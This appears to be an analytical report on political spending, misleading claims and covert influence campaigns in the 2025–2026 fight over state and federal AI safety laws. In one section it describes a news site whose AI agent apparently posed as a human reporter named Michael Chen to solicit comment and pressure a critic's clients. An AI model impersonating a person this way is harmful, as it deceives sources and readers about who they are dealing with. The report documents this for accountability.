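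The silence makes sense, given that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. It also means that a win for one of these candidates provides almost no evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future looks more successful mainly because it backed so many candidates in safe seats, and it did poorly in riskier races. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists House candidates in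 North Carolina and Montana who also lost with the group's support.

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. When Bores lost in late June, he was still the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, so it had not yet opposed even Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The candidates the network supported didn't reliably agree with it either. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

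### Intimidation or protected speech

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. The campaign fits the broad meaning of intimidation, whatever its purpose. A state legislator with a few hundred thousand dollars in her campaign account would be unwise to ignore what happened to Bores. She might also know that Al Olszewski, who is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), lost a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC in the same network bought $877,000 in ads for his opponent.

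Critics also object to the subject of the ads. If a group attacks a legislator's AI bill, she can defend it and voters can decide who is right. If it attacks her over immigration instead, she can win the argument about AI and still lose the election. The group has then used voters to punish her for a bill they may well have approved of. This seems to be the best argument against the method, and it applies even if the ads are entirely true.

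Innovation Council, a pro-AI nonprofit that reportedly planned to spend $100 million, was more explicit than Leading the Future. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the group's leader, former Trump aide Taylor Budowich, said it would support policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't", which is a threat, though a lawful one.

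The defense of this spending is that elections work this way. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government can't limit what corporations spend on political speech that they don't coordinate with candidates. Unions, gun owners and environmental groups also campaign against legislators who oppose them, and hope other legislators notice. No super PAC can remove anyone from office without persuading voters. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* quotes Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto company Coinbase, making the case more pragmatically: "Money moves the needle. For better or worse, that's how our system works."

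A rule against spending money to make an example of a legislator would be very hard to write, because it would have to distinguish an intention to warn others from an intention to win, and most campaigns have some of both. Bores's complaint about the Palantir ads is narrower and stronger, because false statements about a person can be defamatory, although he would have had to meet the stricter standard for public figures. On disclosure, Leading the Future names its main donors in its filings, but it routed more than $30 million of its spending through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog has alleged that this broke federal rules.

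Supporters of AI safety bills have used the same tactics. In Illinois in March 2026, Think Big spent more than $1 million promoting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million attacking him, according to Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). Jackson lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of AI, has promised to oppose candidates the industry backs, and spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost. Carson objects to descriptions of Public First as Anthropic's tool, saying that it raised $30 million from nonprofits before the company gave anything and that the fight is between "two philosophical movements" with wealthy supporters on each side. This is a fair answer to the charge that Public First is a front, but it doesn't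 distinguish the group's methods from its rival's. If large sums spent on unrelated issues intimidate legislators, that criticism applies to both groups.

### Whether any legislator backed down

No legislator is known to have said publicly that she dropped or softened an AI safety bill because of Leading the Future. The closest example is Hochul's decision to weaken the RAISE Act before signing it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* notes that news of her plans emerged shortly after the first ads against Bores began. But the timing is the only evidence of a connection. The ads did not target Hochul, and she rewrote the bill to resemble California's SB 53, which was about to take effect for many of the same companies. She also made her changes in the same month that Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws.

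Legislators in Louisiana admitted to shelving AI bills over the threat to their state's federal funding, so politicians will sometimes explain why they backed down. But it is easier to admit to protecting the state's broadband money than to protecting one's own seat. A legislator who was frightened early enough would never have filed a bill, and so would not have to explain dropping one.

Legislators' public actions mostly suggest that the spending did not deter them. Within months of the Illinois primaries, the state's legislature almost unanimously passed the strictest AI safety law in the country. OpenAI supported the bill, however, so voting for it took less courage than the margin suggests. Leading the Future also lost some of its ability to make threats. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, backed out of giving the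 network another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Campaign finance experts disagree about whether the spending will sway the next Congress. Before the election, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, said in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off once the new members took office. With the results known, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members would be "much more frightened" of angry voters than of pro-AI money. But the network could stop a federal AI safety bill without frightening most of Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means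 that 41 reluctant senators would be enough to block it.

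## False and disputed claims about what bills would do

Opponents can also fight an AI safety bill by misdescribing it. Such claims are easier to check than most because anyone can compare them with the bill. California's vetoed SB 1047 is the best case to check because both sides argued about it in writing. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published on July 1, Wiener (2024) accused the two investment firms of distorting his bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him point by point on August 2. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a think tank commentary published two days before the veto, assesses the most common claims, but it looks only at the opponents' errors, so its assessments also need checking.

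Legislators rewrote the bill repeatedly, so a claim that was fair about one draft could be false about the next. The table compares three versions: the original, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024); the June draft, as printed in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024); and the version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). "Covered models" are the models the bill applied to, and fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training.

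| Provision | February | June | Final, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in a safety certificate | Perjury | Perjury | Ordinary civil liability |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or follow the safety rules | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Same, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
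| Shutdown duty | All copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's letter of June 2024 warned that, because of the penalty of perjury in California's AI safety bill, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the passage.

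The June draft did contain that penalty. Every year, a covered company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying, so most developers would never have had to sign a certificate. The certificate would also have had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and how likely the company's safety plan was to fail.

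Perjury, however, requires a lie. California's *Penal Code section 118*, as published by Public.Law, defines it as willfully stating as true a material matter that one "knows to be false". An officer who honestly underestimates what a model can do has made a mistake, and Wiener wrote in his reply that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings agreed, and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove.

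Critics had a better legal argument, which a16z's letter did not use. Section 125 of the same code, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as a knowing falsehood. In Justia's *People v. Bass*, a man said he had relied on a prescription form, and a California appeals court said he had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly", which might well be perjury. An officer who swore without qualification that a model was safe, when she did not know that it was, could therefore have been at risk. But the certificate required an assessment, not a guarantee, and she could have protected herself by describing the tests and saying what she believed.

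In its August letter, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. It now argued that officers would have to make judgment calls about vague matters and might face charges for leaving out a remote danger. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. That prediction is quite plausible. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that leading researchers disagreed about which protections were "appropriate", so an officer could hardly be sure that her company had them.

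Y Combinator's claim was false for every draft of the bill, because failing to foresee something is not perjury. Until Wiener removed the perjury penalty on August 15, it was reasonable to have the narrower fear that developers would have to swear to vague standards and might face an ambitious prosecutor. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, mixes the false claim with the reasonable fear. It compares the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang, but the comparison would work only if Ford had lied to the state about the car.

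### Proof that a model can never cause harm

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (June 19, 2024), a16z partner Anjney Midha told the firm's readers that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the harms the bill listed. This was false, because the draft in print that day required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

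Midha's claim may come from the February draft, but it treats a condition for an exemption as a duty for every developer. Under that draft, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. That is a demanding standard, and the California Legislature's April draft kept it, but excused good-faith errors that developers reported promptly. A developer who couldn't meet the standard could still train the model by following the safety rules, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

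The California Chamber of Commerce had a much better objection to the exemption, which was that a developer had to decide whether a model would be dangerous before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

Midha also complained that developers would be held responsible for models that other people had modified. The complaint had a real basis in the June draft, which kept the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing power at which the bill covered a new model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that much further training. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (small pieces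 of text), while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, according to leaked figures. The August amendments eased the problem by excluding harms that the developer's own model had not caused or "materially enabled".

By August a16z had stopped talking about proof and was complaining that the bill said only what "reasonable assurance" did not mean, which was a fair objection to vague text. Wiener then changed the standard to "reasonable care", which courts have applied to negligence for centuries. Brookings thinks the false version of the claim probably contributed to the change, and that the result was more legal certainty but less rigorous safety work.

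### Burdens on small startups

This complaint had some merit in February. The bill set no minimum cost, and it covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As methods improved, cheaper models would have met that test. By June Wiener had added the $100 million minimum, partly to protect startups, and the bill no longer included the performance test.

After that, the claim that the bill directly regulated small startups was false. According to the committee, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. Midha objected that nobody knew whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries or the cost of data, but the bill counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices.

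Some of a16z's August arguments were also flawed. The firm said that several startups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training, but raising that much is not the same as spending $100 million on computing power for one model. It also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as if the bill already covered them. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three had used that much in their original training. The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

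Wiener also made a mistake, which a16z caught. He wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", although his letter mentioned fine-tuning elsewhere. Under the June text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough counted as a developer regardless of how much it spent. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, and less as computing power got cheaper. Brookings treats a16z's point as simply a misreading of who counted as a developer, which seems too harsh. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

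Opponents also contradicted one another. The venture firm a16z expected falling costs to bring more and more startups under the bill, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and face no regulation. The letter's prediction fits the June text better, because that text exempted any new model that cost less than $100 million, however capable.

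### The end of open-source AI

Midha predicted that the bill's legal risks would leave open-source research in the United States "completely crushed". Y Combinator focused its letter on the shutdown requirement, which it said could be a de facto ban. A developer can shut down a model on its own computers but not the copies that others have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have made open release impossible.

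For months, it was unclear whether the bill imposed that duty. The February draft covered copies within the control of "a person", without saying which person. Wiener wrote in July that he had never meant to include models outside the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear", but the June text was still unclear. It limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included unmodified copies, but a separate line listed "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out in August. Brookings, which found most of the opponents' claims false, called this one ambiguous. Legislators later added "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models.

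A more careful version of the objection, that the bill could discourage companies from giving away their most powerful models, still applied after the amendments. Brookings notes that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model was not reasonable care if its safeguards could be removed that easily, though ordinary negligence law may already have had some of the same deterrent effect. The International Center for Law & Economics' coalition letter conceded that the bill would not ban existing open models and predicted a "gradual" phasing out near the frontier. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* likewise acknowledges that no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations. The predictions about frontier models are arguable, but the claim that the bill would end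 open-source AI was misleading because it extended a risk at the frontier to thousands of smaller models that the bill did not cover.

### Misleading claims by the bill's supporters

Wiener's most misleading claim, made to the two firms, was that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June draft let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe, and seek civil penalties without showing harm. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI later subpoenaed, was then working for one of the bill's sponsors. His list of changes, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, confirms that only the August text limited those penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Before those amendments, Goldman (2024) had repeated Wiener's description in Fortune without correcting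 it, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

He also went too far in rebutting claims about jail. "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison," he says in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Under the bill's text that month, an officer who deliberately lied in a certificate could have gone to prison. He was more precise in his July letter, where he said criminal liability was limited to people who intentionally lied to the government.

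Sympathetic journalists made smaller errors. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which accuses a16z of "outright lies", says the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", overlooking the stricter wording of February and April. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that 77 percent of Californians supported the bill. The figure came from a survey of likely voters commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, which Politico identified as the bill's sponsor. The poll may still be accurate, but the article should have told readers who commissioned it.

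### Claims about SB 53, the RAISE Act and AI "hoaxes"

The complaint about startups returned in 2025, although the new bills were narrower. In an August letter to Governor Newsom about SB 53, OpenAI warned against regulation that would drive startups out of the state. This was misleading as an argument about SB 53, because the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI also requested another way to comply, which was a policy proposal rather than a factual claim. Calling it "harmonization" was spin, though, because OpenAI would have avoided much of the bill.

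Anthropic made a similar mistake about the RAISE Act. When New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill then covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, replied that he had designed it to exclude small companies. Anthropic generally supports AI safety laws, so Clark more likely misjudged the bill's reach than meant to deceive.

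Leading the Future said that the RAISE Act would help China win the race for AI leadership. Nobody can yet test this prediction. The network later endorsed the amended law, which could mean that it never believed its warning or that it found the amended version tolerable.

Taylor Budowich's Innovation Council went further and attacked the concerns behind such bills. Popular Information found that the group had created web pages describing worries about AI safety, lost jobs and data centers' energy use as "hoaxes". The group took the pages offline, but Bing had already indexed them. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the group was accusing people who raise these concerns of not believing them. The accusation is hard to believe of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about AI's dangers under their own names for years. Someone can reasonably think they overestimate the dangers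 without thinking they are dishonest.

The group may have withdrawn the pages without knowing that the accusation was false. Its public site was still bare at the time, and someone may have put drafts online by accident or decided that the tone was a mistake. Budowich is not known to have explained the withdrawal.

### Whether the speakers knew

Y Combinator and a16z campaigned against SB 1047 under their own names, so their false claims about the bill were disinformation only if the firms knew they were false. No internal message or testimony has come to light showing that anyone at either firm disbelieved its public claims.

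The indirect evidence against a16z is fairly strong on the claim about jail. The introduction to Midha's interview says that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state could land a developer in jail, which is roughly right, so the firm evidently had the accurate version available. But further down the same page, Midha says that no rational founder would "risk jail time" under a bill that punished developers for other people's misuse. The interview also advises readers to start by reading the bill, which stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

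It is less clear that Y Combinator had access to a correction. Wiener (2024) complained of inaccurate claims on social media in an open letter on May 20, a month before the founders' letter, but he did not rebut the jail claim in detail until after the founders' letter was out. The founders who signed may well have trusted Y Combinator's reading of the bill. Chamber of Progress, by contrast, repeated the prison claim while acknowledging that Wiener had denied it. But it quoted the perjury clause correctly and seems to have believed that the clause supported its argument.

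Careless reading could explain much of this. The drafts changed every few weeks, and several of the false claims read like exaggerations of language in an earlier draft. Wiener wrote the bill, so he had less excuse for misdescribing when the attorney general could sue, but there is no evidence that he knew his sentence was wrong either. a16z's claim about proof looks at least reckless by the standard American courts apply to false statements about public figures. Lovely calls it a lie, which goes beyond the evidence.

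The best evidence that someone at a16z left a claim up after admitting it was wrong comes from a different dispute. In November 2023 the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their answers, had been "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner, later retracted this but, according to Lovely, still had the claim pinned to his Twitter profile months afterward.

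## Fake reporters, fake accounts and paid voices

Y Combinator and a16z made their claims about SB 1047 under their own names. Since 2025, other participants in the fight over AI policy have used false names or not disclosed who was paying them. Whether or not their claims are true, audiences can't weigh them properly without knowing who is making or funding them.

These campaigns deceive people in three ways. Some invent a speaker, such as a reporter or a nurse's aide. Others secretly pay a real person, usually an influencer, to express an opinion. A group can also collect real people's names through advertising and present the list as a popular movement, which misleads legislators about how many voters care.

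Most of the findings come from The Midas Project, which isn't neutral. It campaigns against OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in 2025, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, believes that the political network around Leading the Future used an anonymous account to attack him. The group publishes its investigations in Model Republic. The articles usually show the posts, code or links behind a claim, so outsiders can check much of the work, but the headlines sometimes overstate the evidence. Much of the press coverage just retells the articles. Journalists outside the group uncovered the offers of $5,000 a video and the list of "grassroots" supporters.

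### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Encode to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. He wrote on behalf of The Wire by Acutus, a website that advertised "independent reporting". Chen had already chosen a title for the story, framed it in loaded terms and offered only a written Q&A. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, forwarded the email to Johnston, who found no trace online of a Michael Chen at Acutus.

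None of this proves that a reporter is fake, since the name is common and many real reporters ask loaded questions. So in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston examined the site itself. It had no named editors and no bylines, yet it had published 94 articles since its launch on December 29, 2025. He ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 69 percent as entirely AI-generated and 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and classed only three articles as human work. Johnston finds it credible when the company behind Pangram claims that the program almost never raises false alarms. But even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish an automated newsroom from a reporter who has a chatbot write up his notes.

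The site's code, which any visitor can read in their browser, was more revealing. Acutus's operators had left parts of their private editing tool in it. One form had a box for background information "for the AI to use when generating questions and writing the story" and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other parts of the code referred to an "AI interviewer" and to an "agent" that would submit interviews for review. Chen was almost certainly a piece of software, which would explain why he didn't offer a phone call.

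Johnston also found a public address on the site that returned its whole database of stories, including each story's editing log. An AI checked the drafts for things such as accurate quotes and reliable sources, and someone, presumably a person, decided how to handle each problem it flagged. In the median story, 44 seconds passed between the first and last of these decisions, and the story typically went online about 10 seconds later. The 44 seconds may not cover all the human work, because the operator could have read a draft carefully before making the first decision. But the AI marked 42 of the 94 stories "needs_revision", and the operator published them anyway.

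Some of the people quoted were real. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he thought was the work of "a number of independent journalists". Other quotations seem to have come from existing web pages, or from anonymous Republican strategists whose remarks closely suited the article.

To find out who ran the site, Johnston looked at who promoted it and who gained from it. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, head of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and a surprising number of the stories were about New Hampshire and Maine. Several stories also suited Novus's clients. In January the site attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage prescription drug coverage for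 insurers, ten days before Trump signed a law to reform them. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, had lobbied for that law and appears on Novus's public client list. The site's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, though the published article quoted nobody from PhRMA. Another article quoted Hynes himself as an outside expert on housing.

The same client list includes Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. Transformer has separately reported close ties between the firm and the AI industry's campaign. About 15 percent of Acutus's stories covered AI, and those stories attacked Anthropic and state regulation much as the super PAC's allies did. Johnston concluded that the super PAC "may be using" the site, though his headline said the super PAC "appears to be funding it". In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending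 to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, which is fair because a public relations firm's client list doesn't show which client ordered which article.

Leading the Future's reply on X was better evidence than Johnston's. The super PAC denied using the platform and denied the more serious charge, that it had known about it. But it said that "a third-party vendor" apparently had used the platform, and that it had stopped working with that vendor. The newsletter Obsolete, which is critical of the AI industry, reprints the statement. Unless Leading the Future was mistaken about its own contractor, a company it paid did use Acutus. The super PAC didn't name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

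Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that in August the site was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article, and describes it as a failure with almost no traffic. It also overstates Johnston's findings, saying that almost all the site's articles supported Novus's clients and causes, when he had written that more than a third read like paid advocacy. But Acutus's operators may have cared less about human readers than about getting chatbots to pass the stories on, since the site let other publishers reprint them for free and gave AI companies' web crawlers generous permission to copy them.

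A fake reporter can also do harm without having any readers. John Sherman, a broadcast journalist turned AI safety advocate, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that it had asked each of them whether they intended to keep working with him. One had "privately indicated" that it no longer did, according to the article. Asking a critic's customers whether they will drop him puts his income at risk before anything is published, although a real newspaper could reasonably have covered the remark. These customers also had no way of knowing who was asking.

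### "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. In July 2025 an account named "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X, ten days after Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, filed its incorporation papers in Nevada. At first it posted generic jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI started campaigning in public, it switched to AI and began sparring with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Jonathan Doomer had started posting about AI on exactly the same day. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the accounts to the super PAC. (Taylor Lorenz is a journalist who covers influencers.)

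If they are right, one side of the AI debate was writing both sides' arguments. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the crude pro-AI material, which included personal attacks on legislators and advocates, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics.

Jonathan Doomer made those critics look unhinged. According to Obsolete, one of his posts showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In others he compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers' ventilation.

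The dryer lint suggests parody, which is lawful and often obvious. But a man who says he gave up his job for the cause and posts pictures of rifles can easily pass for a real extremist. People associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman's property. If anyone on their side was secretly writing it, that person was fabricating evidence for the complaint.

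The Tech Oversight Project's headline states as fact that Leading the Future funded "false-flag" calls for violence, meaning calls staged to look like its opponents' work. The article is more careful and links the accounts to "people connected to" the super PAC. It adds that almost everyone who amplified the content was affiliated with the network, including its leader, Josh Vlasto, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. Sharing the meme was in poor taste, but it doesn't show who made it or paid for it.

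Obsolete also reports that Johnston found pornographic bots named Melanie boosting posts affiliated with groups that Leading the Future backs. Bots sometimes promote strangers' posts to look real, so these bots are weaker evidence of a hidden campaign than the two Doomers.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

A much larger set of fake personas focused mainly on chip exports, which legislators often debate alongside AI safety. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence believed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of accounts defended him. Six of them pointed out, in almost identical wording, that Huang had said in May that China would not get the company's Blackwell or Rubin chips. (Huang resigned later in November.) Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*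 traces these accounts to a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets.

The accounts had started supporting Nvidia a year earlier and had since posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They mostly opposed limits on selling advanced chips to China, but they also attacked Anthropic's views on safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. They posed as ordinary people, such as day traders, a data scientist, a nurse's aide and a pencil artist. X listed about 80 percent of them as based in the United States but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong, which suggests that the operators were disguising their internet connections. The network also backed the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. A genuine grassroots movement is unlikely to have both interests.

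Much of what the accounts wrote to legislators was abuse. They answered a post by the House committee on China and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, with "Peabrains", questioned Representative Bill Huizenga's competence, and called Senator Elizabeth Warren "pure evil". One account sent Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove the same reply three times in eight minutes. None of these messages was a threat, and members of Congress receive far worse. The accounts' most frequent target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for export controls. Together, dozens of them replied to him more than 100 times in about a year, or only about twice a week.

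The deception probably matters more than the rudeness. A congressional aide who skimmed the replies to her boss's posts to see what voters think would have mistaken several fake accounts for real Americans. Repetition also makes a talking point look like common sense, especially when it seems to come from unconnected people, like a nurse's aide and a day trader.

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently learned of the accounts and had tried, so far without success, to identify their source. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The network appears to have served various clients over the years. Nvidia stood to gain from the posts, but so did anyone else who wanted to sell American chips in China. None of this shows that Nvidia was a client.

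Fake accounts have also posted against the industry. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X said about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted messages against data centers. The finding doesn't implicate the many real Americans who object to data centers near their homes. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI company that needs data centers, so he has an interest in how people see the opposition to them.

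### Five thousand dollars a video

Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were pitching influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. Lorenz was offered money herself. The influencers were to present China's technological rise as a threat. According to Obsolete, which quotes her article, a staffer at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her that the goal was to shift public debate subtly.

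IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that influencers were supposed to promote American AI and discuss dangers including risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. The article draws on Lorenz's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm her account. OpenAI has told WIRED and others that it funds neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future.

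Many people sincerely believe that Chinese AI is dangerous, including some who want much stricter rules for American companies. An influencer who takes the $5,000 may well believe it too. Whatever the law requires her to disclose, her viewers would still want to know that she was paid and by whom, because they watch her partly for her unpaid opinions. Opponents of state AI laws often argue that such laws will help China win, so a video about China that never mentions regulation can still make a safety bill harder to pass.

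### The same words and the same typo

Payment is harder to prove when nobody leaks the offer. On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had attracted little public attention until then. The bill would have Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales.

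Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compares their posts. Seven of the accounts warned in similar terms that the bill would strip Trump of power or control. Three mentioned Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". In two posts, the "AI" in the bill's name was written with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. Someone typing the name would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the two influencers had probably pasted from the same text.

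The text they shared was also misleading. Several influencers described the bill as a Democratic project, and one said "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced it, and every cosponsor was a Republican. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct".

This is good evidence of coordination but not of payment. Activists routinely share talking points without payment, and The Midas Project acknowledged that there might have been no paid campaign. It noted that several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. Laura Loomer, who had the largest following of the group, has strongly denied being paid for her posts. Neither Influenceable nor Nvidia, whose chief executive had publicly opposed the bill, replied to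 a request for comment sent on a Friday night.

### Following the influencers' links

The evidence of payment is much stronger for a set of campaigns run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, uses links as evidence, whereas the OVERWATCH article had to rely on wording.

An influencer on X would recommend an article and include a shortened link to it. The link took readers first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article, so quickly that most would never have noticed. Websites routinely count clicks, but here an intermediary was counting them, and it had a reason to know which influencer had brought in each reader. Urban Legend's terms, which Dowdell found in an archived copy of its web code from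 December 2023, promised creators fees for "Conversions" such as clicks, sign-ups or donations.

Dowdell had two main reasons for believing that mycreator.studio belonged to Urban Legend's system. First, many of its links led to pages whose addresses included "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and none included another source without also including Urban Legend. Second, links from another domain, which WIRED identified as Urban Legend's in 2022, were passing through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. An influencer who confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with the company had used such links. One of the influencers in the recent campaigns also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend's site.

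He found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and more than 80 influencers took part in them over more than a year. Some promoted the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia's letter on open-weights AI (models whose inner settings anyone can download) or an interview with Huang. Others attacked "AI doomers", or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Most of the posts contained no sign that anyone had paid for them, though one influencer labeled a post as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

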